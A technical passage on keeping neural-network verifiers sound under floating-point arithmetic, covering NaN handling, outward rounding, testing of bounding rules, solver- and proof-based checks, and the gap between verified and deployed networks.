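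NaN can also turn a failure into a false proof. Any ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a program that reports success unless the bound is zero or negative will report success for NaN. It should report success only if the bound is finite and greater than zero.

Bounds need outward rounding even where the function saturates and looks constant. The true value of tanh(10) is about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ below 1, but single precision rounds it to exactly 1, which is unsound as a lower bound on [10, 12].

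Exponentials overflow in single precision at inputs of about 89, and dividing one infinite value by another gives NaN. Shifting the softmax scores first, as Vertex-Softmax does, prevents the overflow, but very small exponentials can still round to zero. If every shifted score has the interval [−200, 0], the candidate that sets all scores to their lower ends evaluates to 0/0. The program can shift that candidate again by its own largest score, or use the smallest coefficient as a lower bound, because a weighted average of the coefficients is never below the smallest one.

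### A test routine

The following tests catch most programming errors in a bounding rule:

1. Draw thousands of random intervals, with widths from $10^{-8}$ to 100, so that narrow ones are common.
2. Add extreme cases: equal ends, neighbouring floating-point numbers, ends at an inflection point or at the boundary between two cases of the rule, and ends far into saturation.
3. On each interval, compare the stored lines with the function at 10,000 evenly spaced points, the two ends and the touching points, using higher precision than the verifier does.
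4. Run the whole network on random inputs and on inputs from an attack, and check every hidden value against its computed interval.
5. Compute the same intervals by interval arithmetic. Either method may be tighter, but if their results do not overlap, at least one is wrong.
6. Plant a known error, such as a reversed sign, and confirm that the tests find it.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACT, one of the entrants, includes a check like step 4.

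Bounds can pass these tests and still be wrong, because an error can lie between the sampled points. If the sigmoid's upper tangent at 0.917 is too low by $10^{-9}$, it is unsound on a stretch 0.0003 wide. On [−2, 2], 10,000 evenly spaced points are 0.0004 apart and can miss that stretch. Testing the touching point catches this error, but trying every interval is infeasible, because a rule in single precision has about $10^{19}$ pairs of endpoints.

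*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests complete verifiers on 26 trained networks, including sigmoid and tanh networks and vision transformers. The networks contain 206 planted counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases is wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A version for the 2025 competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), uses only ReLU activations, so good results on it don't show whether the rules for smooth functions are sound.

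### Solver checks and interval evaluation

A solver can check that a line bounds a function at every point of an interval. In LinSyn, the solver dReal searches for a point where the gap between the line and the function is at most $\delta$, which Paulsen and Wang set to $10^{-7}$. dReal computes limits on the gap over the interval and splits the interval where those limits are inconclusive. If it proves that no such point exists, the line is sound.

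Because of its tolerance, the solver may reject a sound line that passes within $10^{-7}$ of the curve, but it does not accept an unsound one. LinSyn therefore includes an extra $2\delta$ in its initial margin, which makes the line slightly looser. The guarantee covers only the individual operation, not the ordinary arithmetic that the auto_LiRPA library then applies to the bounds.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi describe a similar safeguard for Vertex-Softmax. The program encloses each shifted exponential in an interval, computes intervals for the numerator and denominator of every candidate, and divides them with outward rounding. The smallest lower endpoint among the resulting intervals is a sound lower bound on the weighted sum.

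In the earlier example with three scores in [−1, 1] and coefficients 0, 1 and 2, the best candidate after the shift is $3e^{-2}/(1 + 2e^{-2})$. If the program uses only the bounds 0.135 and 0.136 for $e^{-2}$, the numerator lies in [0.405, 0.408] and the denominator in [1.270, 1.272]. The quotient is then at least 0.318, just below the exact value of 0.320. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also supply a slower reference program in high-precision decimal arithmetic. Their tests on 361 score boxes found no violations.

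### Machine-proved rules

A solver can prove a bounding rule once for all intervals, instead of checking each line as it arises. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) present ProveSound, which does this for rules written in a small specialized language, in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*. ProveSound assumes that the bounds on an operation's inputs hold, then uses the solver Z3 to prove from the operation's definition that the new bounds hold too. The inputs and their bounds are symbols rather than numbers, so one proof covers networks with any number of layers, provided no layer exceeds a fixed size.

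ProveSound took about 2 seconds to prove DeepPoly's rule for a product, 3 seconds for HardSwish and 197 seconds for max-pooling over up to ten inputs. It also found errors that the researchers had planted at random. The researchers left out sigmoid and tanh because checking whether the bounds hold may be undecidable for such functions, and they suggest adding a method like dReal's in the future.

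A proof that a rule is sound does not cover the code that implements it. On intervals between −3 and 3, the published HardSwish rule uses a chord whose slope has $6(u - l)$ in the denominator. When $l = u$, a program that follows this formula gets NaN. The proof still succeeds because Z3 treats the undefined quotient as an arbitrary number, and a line of any slope through that single point is a valid bound.

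*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings the rule and the program closer together by defining the network once, in the proof assistant Lean. The same definition is used to run the network and to check bounds, including those from an outside verifier. TorchLean explicitly models single-precision arithmetic and can take guaranteed bounds on functions such as exp from outside libraries. The proof does not cover the code that runs on graphics processors.

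### The network that actually runs

Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic usually proves a property of the network computed with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds at every step, so the property may not hold for it. The rounded result can also depend on the order of operations. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Hardware, software and the number of inputs processed together can all change the order.

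*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding made two verifiers unsound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a deployed network's output can fall outside bounds that are correct for the same network in exact real arithmetic. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the computing environment, and every verifier they tested missed the change in at least some cases. They designed these networks to mislead verifiers, so the results do not show how often the problem affects ordinary networks.

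The same paper gives part of the answer. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding does contain the deployed output if the deployed network always uses the same order of operations and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier can use error limits like the one for the 1,000 products, which holds for every order of addition. It can carry these limits through the layers and require the final margin to exceed their total effect. This total is usually tiny for ordinary weights and double precision. With very large weights that cancel each other, the limit becomes too large to be useful, and the verifier should not issue a certificate.

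Checking the network's code directly is still difficult. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran general software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without models of the mathematical library, ESBMC gave 162 answers, all correct. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

Most of the experimental results for smooth operations use ordinary floating point. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition and underlies the GenBaB results, runs in 32- or 64-bit arithmetic. SLiR and LinSyn both pass their lines through auto_LiRPA. Rezazadeh and Davoodi state that their reported verifier results use standard floating point unless marked otherwise. For one setting with clothing images, they measured how far each of the 70 certified cases was from failing, and every margin exceeded $10^{-4}$. This makes it less likely that a rounding error changed a verdict, but it does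 not bound the total error.
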